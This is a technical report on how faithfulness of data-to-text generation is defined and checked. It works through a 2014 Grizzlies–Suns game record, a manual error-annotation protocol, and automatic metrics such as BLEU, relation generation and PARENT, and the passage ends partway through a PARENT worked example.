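# Checking whether generated text is faithful to structured data, with and without symbolic references

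## What it means for a text to be faithful to its data

Data-to-text generation means producing readable text from structured data such as a table, graph or database. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists weather forecasts, financial reports, sports news and health care among its uses. A sports site can turn match statistics into a written report, and a hospital can turn a patient's measurements into a summary for the next doctor. A *data record* is any such input, made up of *fields* (such as "final points, Phoenix"), each with a *value* (such as 91).

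In older systems, a programmer wrote template sentences with empty slots, and the program copied values from the record into them. Such a system can misstate a fact only through a bug or bad source data, as Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) point out in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. Language models write more varied prose and need no hand-made templates, but nothing in how they work ties a number in the output to a field in the input. Onderková (2026) reports in *Thesis Proposal: Intentional Inference for Insight Generation* that high-stakes domains still rely on rules and templates for this reason.

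A language model picks each next word by its probability, given the record and the text so far. "Conley scored 18 points" reads as smoothly as "Conley scored 24 points", so a sentence's fluency is no evidence that its figures are correct. Training can also teach a model to add facts that the record lacks. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces many errors to training examples in which the human-written text contains facts missing from the accompanying table.

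Recent models still make these errors, some far more than others. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), Eida, Anand and colleagues had four open-weight models write up to 20 statements about each of 100 small statistical tables. Nearly all the statements referred only to columns and values that the tables contained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, that figure was 100%, but only 48.7% of its statements were true. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that further training brought models' descriptions of Wikipedia tables closer to the human-written ones but did not necessarily reduce factual errors. In a hand-checked sample, the models swapped one name for another more often after the training than before.

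Van Deemter (2024) observes in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that errors also do more harm in good prose, because readers take a well-written falsehood more seriously than a clumsy one. How many errors are tolerable depends on what the text is used for. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, suggest fewer than one error per story for published sports reports and fewer than one per thousand texts for reports that support clinical decisions.

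### The record of one game

The examples from here on come from one basketball game, which the Memphis Grizzlies won in Phoenix in November 2014. Thomson and Reiter used this game to illustrate their method.

| | Memphis Grizzlies (visitors) | Phoenix Suns (home) |
|---|---|---|
| Points at half-time | 46 | 52 |
| Final points | 102 | 91 |
| Season record after the game (wins–losses) | 5–0 | 3–2 |
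| Points by player | Mike Conley 24, Marc Gasol 18 | Isaiah Thomas 15 |

Real systems receive much more data than this, and not always in the same form. The systems that Thomson and Reiter studied had points per quarter and for the whole game but no half-time score, which this record includes as a separate field. The small record also has gaps that will matter later. It has no day or arena, lists only three players, and contains nothing about the games before or after this one.

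### Faithful to the data or true in the world

A text is *faithful* to a data record if the record supports every statement in the text. "Supports" has a fairly exact meaning here, taken from the logical relation of entailment. One text *entails* another if the truth of the first makes the second true. A record can also entail a statement if each of its fields is read as a short statement ("Conley's points: 24"). A statement *s* is then faithful to a record *D* when *D* entails *s*, written *D* ⊨ *s*. Van Deemter bases an analysis of generation errors on this relation and explicitly excludes real-world truth from the analysis.

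A statement can be true without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of errors in machine-written summaries, gives the example of a source text that contains the claim that water has a smell. The statement "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful to that text. If a scorer had typed 42 instead of 24 for Conley, a report that he scored 42 points would be faithful to the data but false.

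Facts missing from the record are harder to judge. Thomson and Reiter discuss a sentence that gave the Suns' next game as an away match against the Boston Celtics, although the system had no information about the next game. The Suns in fact played at home to the Sacramento Kings, so the sentence was wrong by any standard. If the system had happened to write "at home against the Sacramento Kings", the sentence would have been true of the world but still an error when judged against the data, because nothing in the record supported it.

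Thomson and Reiter used the real world as their standard, and their later paper with Sundararajan makes the fullest case for it. They think it fits what users want, because much of a written summary's advantage over a table comes from inferences that are very likely but not certain. For example, the record above lists the Suns as the home team, so a writer will conclude that the game took place in Phoenix. This is nearly always true, but the record does not entail it, because the NBA stages some games abroad. The data standard always marks "in Phoenix" as an error, while the world standard does so only in the rare case where the game was played elsewhere. The world standard also has practical advantages. An annotator who knows basketball can look facts up on familiar websites without first learning what the system's input contained. And when a system draws on databases, free-text reports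 and the web, nobody can say exactly what its data were.

It makes sense to judge a text against its data when the facts can't be checked independently. A patient's chart may be the only account of the facts that anyone has, and an automatic checker often has only the record. A system that invents sports fixtures will sometimes be right, but the reader can't tell when. Ji and colleagues note that such additions are sometimes correct and even helpful, but that most of the literature treats them with caution because they can't be verified from the source.

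Sometimes the user needs the text to follow the data even when the data contradict common knowledge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts, some of them deliberately false. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout was instructed to preserve all values exactly, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. A model could make the same kind of error with a newly revised statistic, replacing it with the outdated one it learned in training. Such errors seem to be uncommon, since on matched inputs false facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

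For older systems, the two standards seldom gave different results. Thomson and colleagues found that when neural systems made statements that couldn't be checked against the input data, the statements were almost always false. Those systems dated from 2017 to 2020 and were trained mainly on a few thousand game reports. Present-day models are trained on far more text and will probably add true facts that aren't in the data more often, so the choice of standard matters more now.

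*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that people should specify the reference world, the inputs the model can see, and the rule for settling conflicts before calling an output a hallucination. In this report, the reference world is by default the data record, which takes precedence over common knowledge when the two conflict. "Faithful" and "error" are therefore defined relative to the record, except where a study, such as Thomson and Reiter's, judged texts against the real world.

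### Contradicted, unsupported and omitted

The record *contradicts* the statement "The Grizzlies led at half-time", since 46 is less than 52. This is written *D* ⊨ ¬*s*, meaning that the record *D* entails that the statement *s* is false. The statement "The Suns have lost two games in a row" is *unsupported*, meaning that the record neither confirms nor refutes it, because a team with three wins and two losses may or may not have lost its last two games. Ji and colleagues call contradicted output "intrinsic hallucination" and unsupported output "extrinsic hallucination", and both terms are common.

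The same wording can be faithful to one record and unfaithful to another. Ji and colleagues give the example of a statement that the Houston Rockets had "won two straight games", which is unsupported because the table gave only their 18 wins and 5 losses. A similar sentence about Memphis would be faithful, because a team with five wins and no losses must have won five in a row. Claims about who led a team in scoring are harder to check when the record lists only some of its players. The record contradicts "Gasol led the Grizzlies in scoring", since Conley had more points. "Conley led the Grizzlies in scoring" is true in the world, but the record lists only two Memphis players, so it supports the claim only if we assume that no unlisted teammate outscored him.

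Whether a text is faithful depends on what a reader would take it to say in context. After a sentence about the Memphis players Conley and Gasol, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" suggests that Thomas also played for Memphis. He did score 15 points, but he played for another team. Schemes for marking errors by hand therefore have a separate category for such cases.

With an *omission*, the fault lies in what the text fails to convey. The record holds a fact, and the text does not entail it. Van Deemter combines the two directions by asking whether the input entails the output and whether the output entails the input. Take a restaurant that the input describes as Italian and cheap:

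- "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, because the price has gone missing.
- "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong.
- "A veggie restaurant" is logically independent of the input: neither entails the other, and both could be true.
- "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input.

The scheme can be difficult to apply. Calò tested it on real data-to-text output in the 2026 doctoral thesis *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, and human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain.

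Van Deemter restricts the full analysis to systems meant to express everything in their input. Thomson and colleagues also note that long reports must leave things out, since 300 words cannot convey 1,000 data points. They treat the choice of what to include as a matter of selection, not accuracy. A bad selection can still mislead, though. A report on the Phoenix game containing only the sentence "The Suns outscored the Grizzlies 52–46 in the first half" would be faithful, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the Suns had won.

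Omissions should be counted separately from unsupported facts. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts examined 100 outputs from each of three systems. BART, an older language model fine-tuned for the task, included unsupported facts in 40% of its outputs and omitted information from 25%. A rule-based system coded by language-model agents included no unsupported facts but omitted information from 6% of its outputs.

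### Copied, computed and interpreted

Statements also differ in how much work lies between the record and the sentence, and this largely decides how anyone can check them.

"Mike Conley scored 24 points" repeats a *copied value*. To check it, one finds the right field and compares.

"The Grizzlies won the second half 56–39" contains *computed values*, which are not in the record but follow from it: 102 − 46 = 56 for Memphis and 91 − 52 = 39 for Phoenix. Checking them requires knowing which fields to use and which operation to perform. A sentence without numbers can also depend on a computation. For example, "Memphis beat Phoenix" depends on comparing 102 with 91.

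"The Grizzlies needed a strong second half to beat the Suns" is an *interpretation*. The record supports it on any ordinary reading, since Memphis trailed by six at the break and then outscored Phoenix by 17. Arithmetic can confirm "needed", because Memphis would have lost if the teams had scored equally in the second half, but no rule fixes how large a margin makes a half "strong".

Some words that look vague have agreed conditions. Eida and colleagues take "most people over 70 are retired or self-employed" to be true when more than half of the people over 70 in the table are retired or self-employed. If *R* is the set of people over 70 and *S* is the set of people who are retired or self-employed, the condition is |*R* ∩ *S*| > ½|*R*|, which a program can test by counting rows. Defining a strong half as one won by ten points or more would make "strong" computable in the same way. Without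 a definition, there is no agreed answer, as in van Deemter's example of whether a temperature above 22 °C makes "a warm day".

Unstated assumptions also make faithfulness hard to judge. Onderková and Dušek argue in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that judging it requires a complete set of premises, which is often unavailable. One of their tables lists a racing driver with a Maserati and two versions of the Alfa Romeo 159. The human-written claim that he drove two different cars is true only if the two Alfas count as one car. Ordinary language allows some latitude of this kind, within limits. "The Suns tired after half-time" is unsupported because the record contains nothing about fatigue, even though the statement may sound like another reading of the 56–39 score.

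### Scores for texts and for checkers

The *supported share* of a text is the fraction of its statements that the record supports. *Coverage* is the fraction of the relevant facts in the record that the text states correctly. Suppose a report makes four statements: Memphis beat Phoenix 102–91; Conley scored 24 points; Memphis led at half-time; the Suns next play Sacramento at home. The record supports the first two, contradicts the third and has no information about the fourth, so the supported share is 2/4. Coverage depends on which facts count as relevant. If these are the final score, the half-time score, both teams' season records and the points of the three players, the report states two of the seven correctly, so coverage is 2/7.

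A *checker* is any procedure, human or automatic, that looks for errors in a text. Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its results with a *gold standard*, a list of the text's errors that people have carefully compiled. Suppose the gold standard contains ten errors and the checker flags eight passages, six of which are real errors. Its *precision* is 6/8, the share of flagged passages that are real errors, and its *recall* is 6/10, the share of real errors that it flagged. Some papers also use "precision" for a different quantity, the share of a text that the data supports.

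Another approach has the model write a *symbolic reference*, a marker that names a field in the data, wherever a value from that field should appear. Software then replaces the marker with the value, a step known as *rendering*. The model still writes the *connecting prose* around the references freely. In "Conley led the Grizzlies with 24 points", rendering can guarantee that the 24 matches the field for Conley's points, but someone still has to check "led the Grizzlies".

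## Marking errors by hand to make a gold standard

The protocol that Thomson and Reiter published in 2020 has people mark each error in a text separately instead of rating its overall accuracy. Thomson and colleagues think ratings suit short texts better than long ones. A single rating is hard to give when a report contains many different errors, and it doesn't show developers what went wrong. Merging the marks from different people produces a gold standard that researchers can use to test faster and cheaper checkers.

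### The procedure

Candidate annotators first take a test in which they mark the errors in a text that the researchers have already annotated. They pass if they find at least 70% of the known errors, which in practice meant 14 out of 20. Thomson and Reiter (2022), in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, explain that they did not set a higher pass mark because some of the errors were matters of opinion, such as whether a team "dominated". They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 18 workers who attempted the test, ten made no real effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed took the job, and all three were men who regularly played or watched basketball. Thomson and Reiter doubt that such a marketplace would work for medical and other specialised texts, and suggest hiring annotators directly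 for those.

Each annotator receives the report, four pages of instructions and links to a website of basketball statistics. The annotator highlights every wrong passage and lists it below the text with a category and, where possible, a correction. There are six categories:

- *Number*: a wrong number, in digits or spelled out.
- *Name*: a wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- *Word*: any other wrong word, such as "outscored" for a team that scored less.
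- *Context*: a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of what surrounds it.
- *Not checkable*: a claim that nobody can look up, such as what a player was worried about, or that would take too long to check.
- *Other*: a last resort, mainly for nonsense.

Thomson and Reiter also tried categories closer to linguistic theory, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

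Three people annotate each report, and a curator keeps the errors that at least two of them marked. The curator counts highlights of "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics" as the same error. The majority also decides the category, unless annotators have broken a rule. For example, a wrong day of the week is always a name error, and a wrong score such as "30-20" counts as two errors if both numbers are wrong. Thomson and Reiter tried using five annotators per text, which cost much more and changed the results little.

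### Twelve errors in one report

To illustrate the protocol, Thomson and Reiter combined fragments of several systems' output into a short report on the Grizzlies–Suns game. The report gives the final score correctly but contains twelve errors.

| Words marked | Category | Correction or reason |
|---|---|---|
| "2", in Memphis's record of 5–2 | Number | 0 |
| "Monday" | Name | Wednesday |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | Name | US Airways Center |
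| "strong", of Memphis's first half | Word | Memphis did not do well in the first half |
| "out-scored", of Memphis in the first half | Word | The Suns scored more |
| "59", Memphis's first-half points | Number | 46 |
| "42", Phoenix's first-half points | Number | 52 |
| "leading", of Gasol's 18 points | Word | Conley led the team with 24 |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" | Context | Thomas played for the Suns |
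| "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Not checkable | Sources give averages for whole seasons only |
| "on the road", of the Suns' next game | Word | At home |
| "Boston Celtics", the Suns' next opponents | Name | Sacramento Kings |

Four of the twelve errors are in the sentence about the first half. Correcting only its two numbers would leave the false claim that Memphis outscored Phoenix 46–52, so "out-scored" has to be marked separately. "Strong" does too, because a team that trails by six at half-time has not had a strong half in any ordinary sense.

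"Isaiah Thomas added" counts as a context error because it follows a sentence about the Grizzlies. The claim about Thomas's average could be true, but to check it, an annotator would have to add up his points from every game so far that season, and the instructions limit annotators to a few earlier games.

Thomson and Reiter judged the report against the real world. Judging it against the small record of the game would change the list of errors somewhat. The record contradicts the statements about Memphis's losses, the first half and the leading scorer. It has no information about the day, the arena, Thomas's average or the next game, so the statements about them are unsupported. Two details that Thomson and Reiter left unmarked, "in Phoenix" and "Friday" as the day of the next game, would also count as errors, because the record supports neither.

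### Sentences that are hard to mark

When a false sentence can be corrected in more than one way, annotators must choose the repair with the fewest corrections. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" can be corrected by changing both numbers or only the name, so annotators mark one name error. Later instructions added an order of priority for the categories, with names first and numbers second, but this doesn't resolve every tie. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" can be corrected by changing either the team (to the 76ers) or the player (to Josh Richardson), and both are names. In such cases the curator follows the majority.

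Annotators may have to search for the smallest set of corrections. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a sentence about "the only other Raptor" to score in double figures, "Dwyane Dragic", followed by a string of statistics. Two annotators thought the sentence was about Goran Dragić, who played for the opposing team, and marked seven errors. The third thought it was about Lou Williams, who played for the Raptors, and marked nine. The rule of choosing the smallest set of corrections favours the first reading, although the second changes fewer characters. Thomson and colleagues concede that it isn't clear which annotation is "correct" in any deeper sense.

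Annotators also disagree about what words mean. Some people count three players in a basketball team's "frontcourt" and others two, so the annotators could not agree whether the Bucks' frontcourt "did most of the damage" in one game. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it, partly because people who thought they knew a word didn't look it up. Annotators occasionally disagreed about "led" too. A player with 25 points and no rebounds or assists led his team in scoring, but a teammate with 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists arguably had the better game.

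Nonsense was also difficult to mark, because the annotators struggled to say which words were the errors. One system, for example, wrote that a player's late effort gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118–0 in a playoff series, although it wasn't a playoff game. Thomson and Reiter considered a separate category for nonsense but found it hard to define.

Smaller questions about how to count errors remain open. If "the Bucks" should be "the Lakers", the "they" in the next phrase could be counted as a second error. If a report says that a poorly performing starter "led the bench", this could be one error, or two because he was not a bench player and did not lead. Error counts therefore depend partly on conventions, and a difference of one or two errors between systems means little.

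### What the annotators found

Thomson and Reiter applied the protocol to 21 game stories, seven from each of three neural systems. The stories averaged 289 words. They contained 418 errors, or about 20 per story, and even the best story had seven (Reiter and Thomson, 2020, *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*).

| Category | Errors | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 |
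| Name | 105 | 75 |
| Word | 80 | 29 |
| Context | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| No majority for any category | 21 | 0 |

Each annotator took 20 to 30 minutes per story and was paid $8. With three annotators and Amazon's 20% fee, each story cost about $30 (3 × $8 × 1.2 = $28.80). The researchers also spent half an hour on each story.

Agreement on the categories was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. This measure is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was much better for numbers and names than for words, where all three annotators agreed on only 29 of 80 errors. When one annotator differed from the other two, it was most often because that annotator had not marked anything. Thomson and Reiter checked these cases and found that the annotator had usually missed a real error.

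The same three people later marked 69 more reports by the same systems in two further rounds. The average number of errors per report hardly changed, at 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 in the three rounds. The counts for single categories varied more. Word errors, for example, averaged 4.4, 6.2 and 4.7 per report. Since the annotators were the same each time, we can't tell from these figures whether a different group would have found as many errors.

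Thomson and colleagues then checked the gold standard, which by then had 1,836 entries. The annotators had agreed exactly on 1,040 of these. Four people reviewed the other 796, and at least three of the four confirmed 95% of them. If all the entries with exact agreement are correct, 98% of the list is correct. The review wasn't fully independent, though, because three of the four reviewers were the original annotators.

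It is harder to know how many errors are missing from the list. Each annotator alone found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the corrected list, and any two together found at least 95%. The second figure is bound to be high, because an error normally enters the list only if two of the three annotators marked it, so any pair includes at least one who did. Neither figure accounts for errors that all three overlooked.

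Planted errors give a better idea of what the annotators miss. Thomson and colleagues inserted 355 false names, numbers and words into 40 reports by human writers, and at least two of the three annotators found 94% of them. These were simple substitutions, so annotators probably find a smaller share of subtler errors. The annotators also found 63 genuine errors by the writers, or about 1.6 per report. One writer swapped two digits and gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34. The human writers also made about three uncheckable statements per report, compared with about one for the neural systems, probably because the writers knew things about the teams that weren't in the statistics.

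### The protocol on newer texts

The three neural systems date from 2017, 2019 and 2020, so their 20 errors per story don't show how accurate present-day models are, but the protocol is still in use. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) applied a version of it to 180 game summaries by two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They marked 3,312 errors, about four per 100 words. The older stories had about seven per 100 words, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because the newer models had to summarise a list of more than 450 plays. Both models made about two errors per 100 words when the list gave each play with labelled fields, and six or seven when it gave each play as an ordinary description.

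Sundararajan and her co-authors also split the word category, which had mixed misstated facts with interpretations, into objective and subjective errors. Calling a turnover a rebound is an objective error, which anyone can check against the data. Calling a play a "pivotal moment" is a subjective one, and whether it counts as an error depends on the annotator's judgement.

Researchers have also adapted the categories to other kinds of data. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) gave dates their own category in an earlier study of descriptions of Wikipedia tables about politics, *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*. They also replaced "not checkable" with "addition", for words that go beyond the input. This change moves the protocol from the real-world standard towards the data standard. Agreement was lower than for the basketball stories,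 with a kappa of 0.62.

Other schemes drop the distinction between numbers, names and words. For *FreshTab* (2025), Onderková, Plátek and colleagues paid online workers to highlight errors in statements about Wikipedia tables and label them as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares people and language models as annotators, uses similar labels, including "contradictory" for facts that contradict the data and "not checkable" for facts that annotators can't verify from the data. These two labels match the distinction between contradicted and unsupported statements. The older categories show a developer which kind of word is wrong, but not whether the data contradicts it or just doesn't support it.

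### Scoring a checker against the gold standard

A checker that wants testing must produce the same kind of list as the annotators, giving the position and category of each suspected error. The two lists will rarely match word for word, so Reiter and Thomson planned three steps for comparing them. For each passage that the checker flags, one looks for:

1. an entry in the gold standard with exactly the same words and category;
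2. failing that, the entry of the same category that overlaps most with the flagged words;
3. failing that, the entry of a different category that overlaps most.

If none of these exists, the flag is a false alarm.

The flawed report ends by saying that the Suns play next "on the road against the Boston Celtics on Friday". The gold standard lists two errors here, "on the road" (word) and "Boston Celtics" (name). A checker might flag "the Boston Celtics", "road" and "Friday", all as name errors. The first flag matches an entry of the same category, the second matches one of a different category, and the third is a false alarm. If we ignore categories, the checker has found both errors (recall 2/2), and two of its three flags are right (precision 2/3). For name errors alone, recall is 1/1 and precision is 1/3, while for word errors recall is 0/1.

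One can also score by *token*, which is a single word, number or punctuation mark. The gold standard marks five tokens in this passage and the checker flags five, but only "road", "Boston" and "Celtics" are in both sets. Recall and precision by token are therefore both 3/5. Scoring by token shows how exactly the checker located an error as well as whether it noticed it, which is all that scoring by mistake shows, but it gives longer errors more weight.

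The fewest-corrections rule can unfairly lower a good checker's score. In the Lou Williams example, a checker that flags both wrong numbers has found a real problem, but the gold standard lists only the name. Because the flagged words don't overlap with the listed error, the checker is scored as having one missed error and two false alarms. Thomson and Reiter adjusted for such cases by hand when they tested an early automatic checker.

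### Software flags, one person decides

In 2021 Thomson and Reiter invited research teams to submit checkers and scored the entries on 30 newly annotated reports. The most accurate entry, from Nicolas Garneau and Luc Lamontagne at Université Laval in Canada, combined software with a human annotator.

Garneau and Lamontagne (2021), in *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*, describe software that checks names and numbers with two simple rules. For every name and number in the same sentence, it searches the game statistics for a matching row and column, and if it finds none, it flags a number error. If a name appears nowhere in the statistics, it flags a name error. For word, context and not-checkable errors, the software uses classifiers, statistical models trained on the 60 reports released for training to predict which words are likely to be wrong. These classifiers use only the sentence,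 not the statistics. They often flagged the wrong word, but the annotator found them useful as a hint that something in the sentence needed checking.

The annotator then goes through the report one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences in view and links to the statistics and a calendar. Each word has a menu that already contains the software's suggestion, and the annotator accepts or changes it. The scores by mistake, as Thomson and Reiter report them, were:

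| Category | Recall, software alone | Precision, software alone | Recall, with annotator | Precision, with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.594 | 0.787 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| Number | 0.442 | 0.351 | 0.862 | 0.881 |
| Word | 0.357 | 0.137 | 0.679 | 0.731 |
| Context | 0.000 | – | 0.750 | 0.400 |
| Not checkable | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.391 |
| All errors | 0.503 | 0.334 | 0.841 | 0.879 |

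At the token level, the combined method had a recall of 0.668 and a precision of 0.859. The best fully automatic entry found 69% of the errors, and 84 of the 622 errors were missed by every automatic entry. The Laval annotator did best on claims that can be checked by looking at the statistics and worst on uncheckable claims, where the annotator's decisions lowered recall.

It is uncertain how much the flags contributed. Garneau and Lamontagne point out that they had no second annotator working without flags. Their annotator was not a native English speaker, knew little about basketball at first, and had worked through the 60 training reports before starting on the test. On those training reports, recall was only 0.66 and precision 0.49, so practice probably explains much of the later improvement. Thomson and Reiter's own annotators each had similar recall and higher precision without any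 flags, although they had an advantage because they had helped compile the list. It is clearer that the Laval method saved time. After about 12 hours of preparation, one person took 10 to 15 minutes per report, while the full protocol took three people 20 to 30 minutes each.

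## Automatic checks by word overlap, fact extraction and entailment

Marking errors by hand costs about $30 per game report, so researchers who want to compare many versions of a system need a cheaper method. The simplest automatic method compares the generated text only with a *reference text*, which a person wrote from the same data. Other methods compare the generated text with the data itself by extracting facts from the text and looking them up, matching its words against the table, or testing whether the data entail it.

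### Overlap with a human-written text

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares the word sequences in a generated text with those in a reference. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the share of sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference.

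Suppose a reporter wrote "Mike Conley scored 24 points in the win", and two systems write about the same game:

- "Mike Conley scored 42 points in the win" is false. It shares 7 of its 8 single words with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 runs of three and 1 of its 5 runs of four. Its BLEU score is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^¼ = 0.5.
- "Conley had 24 points for Memphis" is true. It shares three single words and one pair with the reference but no longer run, so its BLEU score is 0.

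Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole collection of texts, where zeros like this one disappear. But BLEU still treats a wrong figure as one changed word, just like a harmless rewording.

BLEU can also rank whole systems in the wrong order. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) compared neural systems with a simple template system on basketball reports. The best neural system scored 14.49 out of 100 on BLEU, and the template system scored 6.78. But when the researchers extracted facts from the texts and checked them against the game data, 99.3% of the template system's facts were correct, compared with 71.8% of the neural system's. The exact figures may be off, because *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) mentions a bug in the original dataset that Wiseman and his colleagues later corrected, but the bug is unlikely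 to explain a gap this large.

Results for summaries of news articles are similar. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.10 between BLEU and human judgements of faithfulness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Thomson and colleagues advise against using BLEU or any other reference-based measure to judge the accuracy of complex reports. There are many correct ways to describe a game, so a text can differ from the reporter's version without containing an error.

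### Extracting facts and looking them up

The method that Wiseman and his co-authors used to count correct facts is known as *relation generation*. It has three steps:

1. Find every player, team and city in a sentence, and every number.
2. For each pair of a name and a number, have a classifier predict how the two are related. It chooses from 39 types, such as points, rebounds and losses, or decides that they are unrelated.
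3. Look up the resulting triple of entity, value and type, such as (Marc Gasol, 18, points), in the game data.

The score is the share of triples extracted from the text that also appear in the data. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) writes it as |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*C*|, where *C* is the set of extracted triples and *S* is the set of triples in the data.

Training the classifier required no hand-labelling. If a reporter's sentence contains "Gasol" and "18", and the data list 18 points for Gasol, the pair becomes a training example for "points". If a player had five rebounds and five assists, the number 5 fits both types, and training accepts either. The extractor was over 90% accurate on new human-written reports, but it found only about 60% of the facts it could have matched to the data. Even the human-written reports scored only 92%, so some of the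 apparent errors in any text will be mistakes by the extractor.

The extraction score misses most of the errors in the flawed report on the Grizzlies–Suns game. A perfect extractor would find eight triples in the report: the wins and losses of both teams, both final scores, Gasol's 18 points and Thomas's 15. Seven are in the record, and the eighth, Memphis's two losses, is wrong. The score is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, even though the report has twelve errors. The extractor has no type for half-time scores or season averages, so it ignores the 59, the 42 and the 19. It also ignores words such as "strong" and "leading" because they are not numbers.

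Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version, which also covered days of the week and each team's next opponent, against their hand-marked errors.

| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.343 | 0.571 |
| Name | 0.388 | 0.755 |

The method can only report errors in numbers and names, which made up about 70% of the errors in the gold standard. It found roughly a quarter of all the errors.

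The extractor misses some statements because their form differs from that of the data. A player has a "double-double" if he reaches ten in exactly two of five statistics, including points and rebounds. The data list the statistics but have no field for double-doubles, and the systems that Thomson and Reiter studied almost always used the term wrongly. Thomson and colleagues also point out that the extractor learns only from facts that match the data, not from invented ones. If it fails to recognise an invented fact as a fact, it produces no triple, and the error doesn't lower the score.

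High scores can therefore be misleading. Two of the systems that Thomson and colleagues studied had relation generation scores above 0.87, but their reports averaged 18.8 and 16.8 errors.

### PARENT: matching words against the table

Extractors have to be built for each kind of data. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduced PARENT, which avoids this by comparing the words of the generated text with both the reference and the table. It is meant for collections whose reference texts contain facts that the table lacks, such as WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with sentences from the articles. In the paper's sample, 62% of the reference texts included information that was not in the table.

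One of the fact boxes describes the drummer Michael Dahlquist, who was born in Seattle. The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the box doesn't mention. Dhingra and his co-authors scored three possible descriptions, identical except for their endings:

| Ending | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
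| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives the false description the highest score because it shares the words "in the" and "band" with the reference. PARENT gives it the lowest.

PARENT needs an estimate of whether the table supports a run of words *g*. The simpler of its two versions uses *w*(*g*), the share of the words in *g* that appear anywhere in the table, in field names or values. The other version estimates from training examples how likely each word is, given the words in the table. Let *c*(*g*) be the number of times *g* occurs in the generated text, *r*(*g*) the number of times it occurs in the reference, and *m*(*g*) the smaller of the two. *Entailed precision* for runs of *n* words is then

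*E*ₚ(*n*) = Σ [*m*(*g*) + (*c*(*g*) − *m*(*g*)) · *w*(*g*)] / Σ *c*(*g*),

where both sums cover all the different runs of *n* words in the generated text. A run that matches the reference gets full credit, and any other run gets credit only as far as its words are in the table. The overall precision *E*ₚ is the geometric mean for *n* = 1 to 4.

*Entailed recall* has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the text repeats, but weights each run by *w*(*g*), so that the text loses little or nothing for leaving out facts that the table lacks:

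*E*ᵣ(reference, *n*) = Σ *m*(*g*) · *w*(*g*) / Σ *r*(*g*) · *w*(*g*).

Here the sums cover the runs in the reference, and PARENT again takes the geometric mean for *n* = 1 to 4. The second part measures how much of the table the text repeats:

*E*ᵣ(table) = (1/*K*) Σ LCS(*v*, text) / |*v*|.

*K* is the number of values in the table, *v* is one of these values, |*v*| is its length in words, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both *v* and the text in the same order, possibly with gaps. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two parts:

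*E*ᵣ = *E*ᵣ(reference)^(1−λ) · *E*ᵣ(table)^λ.

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*E*ₚ*E*ᵣ / (*E*ₚ + *E*ᵣ).

In this example, the table has three fields: player (Mike Conley), team (Memphis Grizzlies) and points (24). The reference is "Conley scored 24 points on Wednesday", and the generated text is "Conley scored 24 points for Memphis". We use single words only, to keep the arithmetic short.

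- **Precision.** "Conley", "scored", "24" and "points" are in the reference. "Memphis" isn't, but it is in the table. "For" is in neither, so *E*ₚ = 5/6. Against the reference alone, it would be 4/6.
- **Recall against the reference.** Only "Conley", "24" and "points" have any weight, because the other words of the reference are not in the table. The text contains all three, so this part is 3/3 = 1, and the missing "Wednesday" costs nothing.
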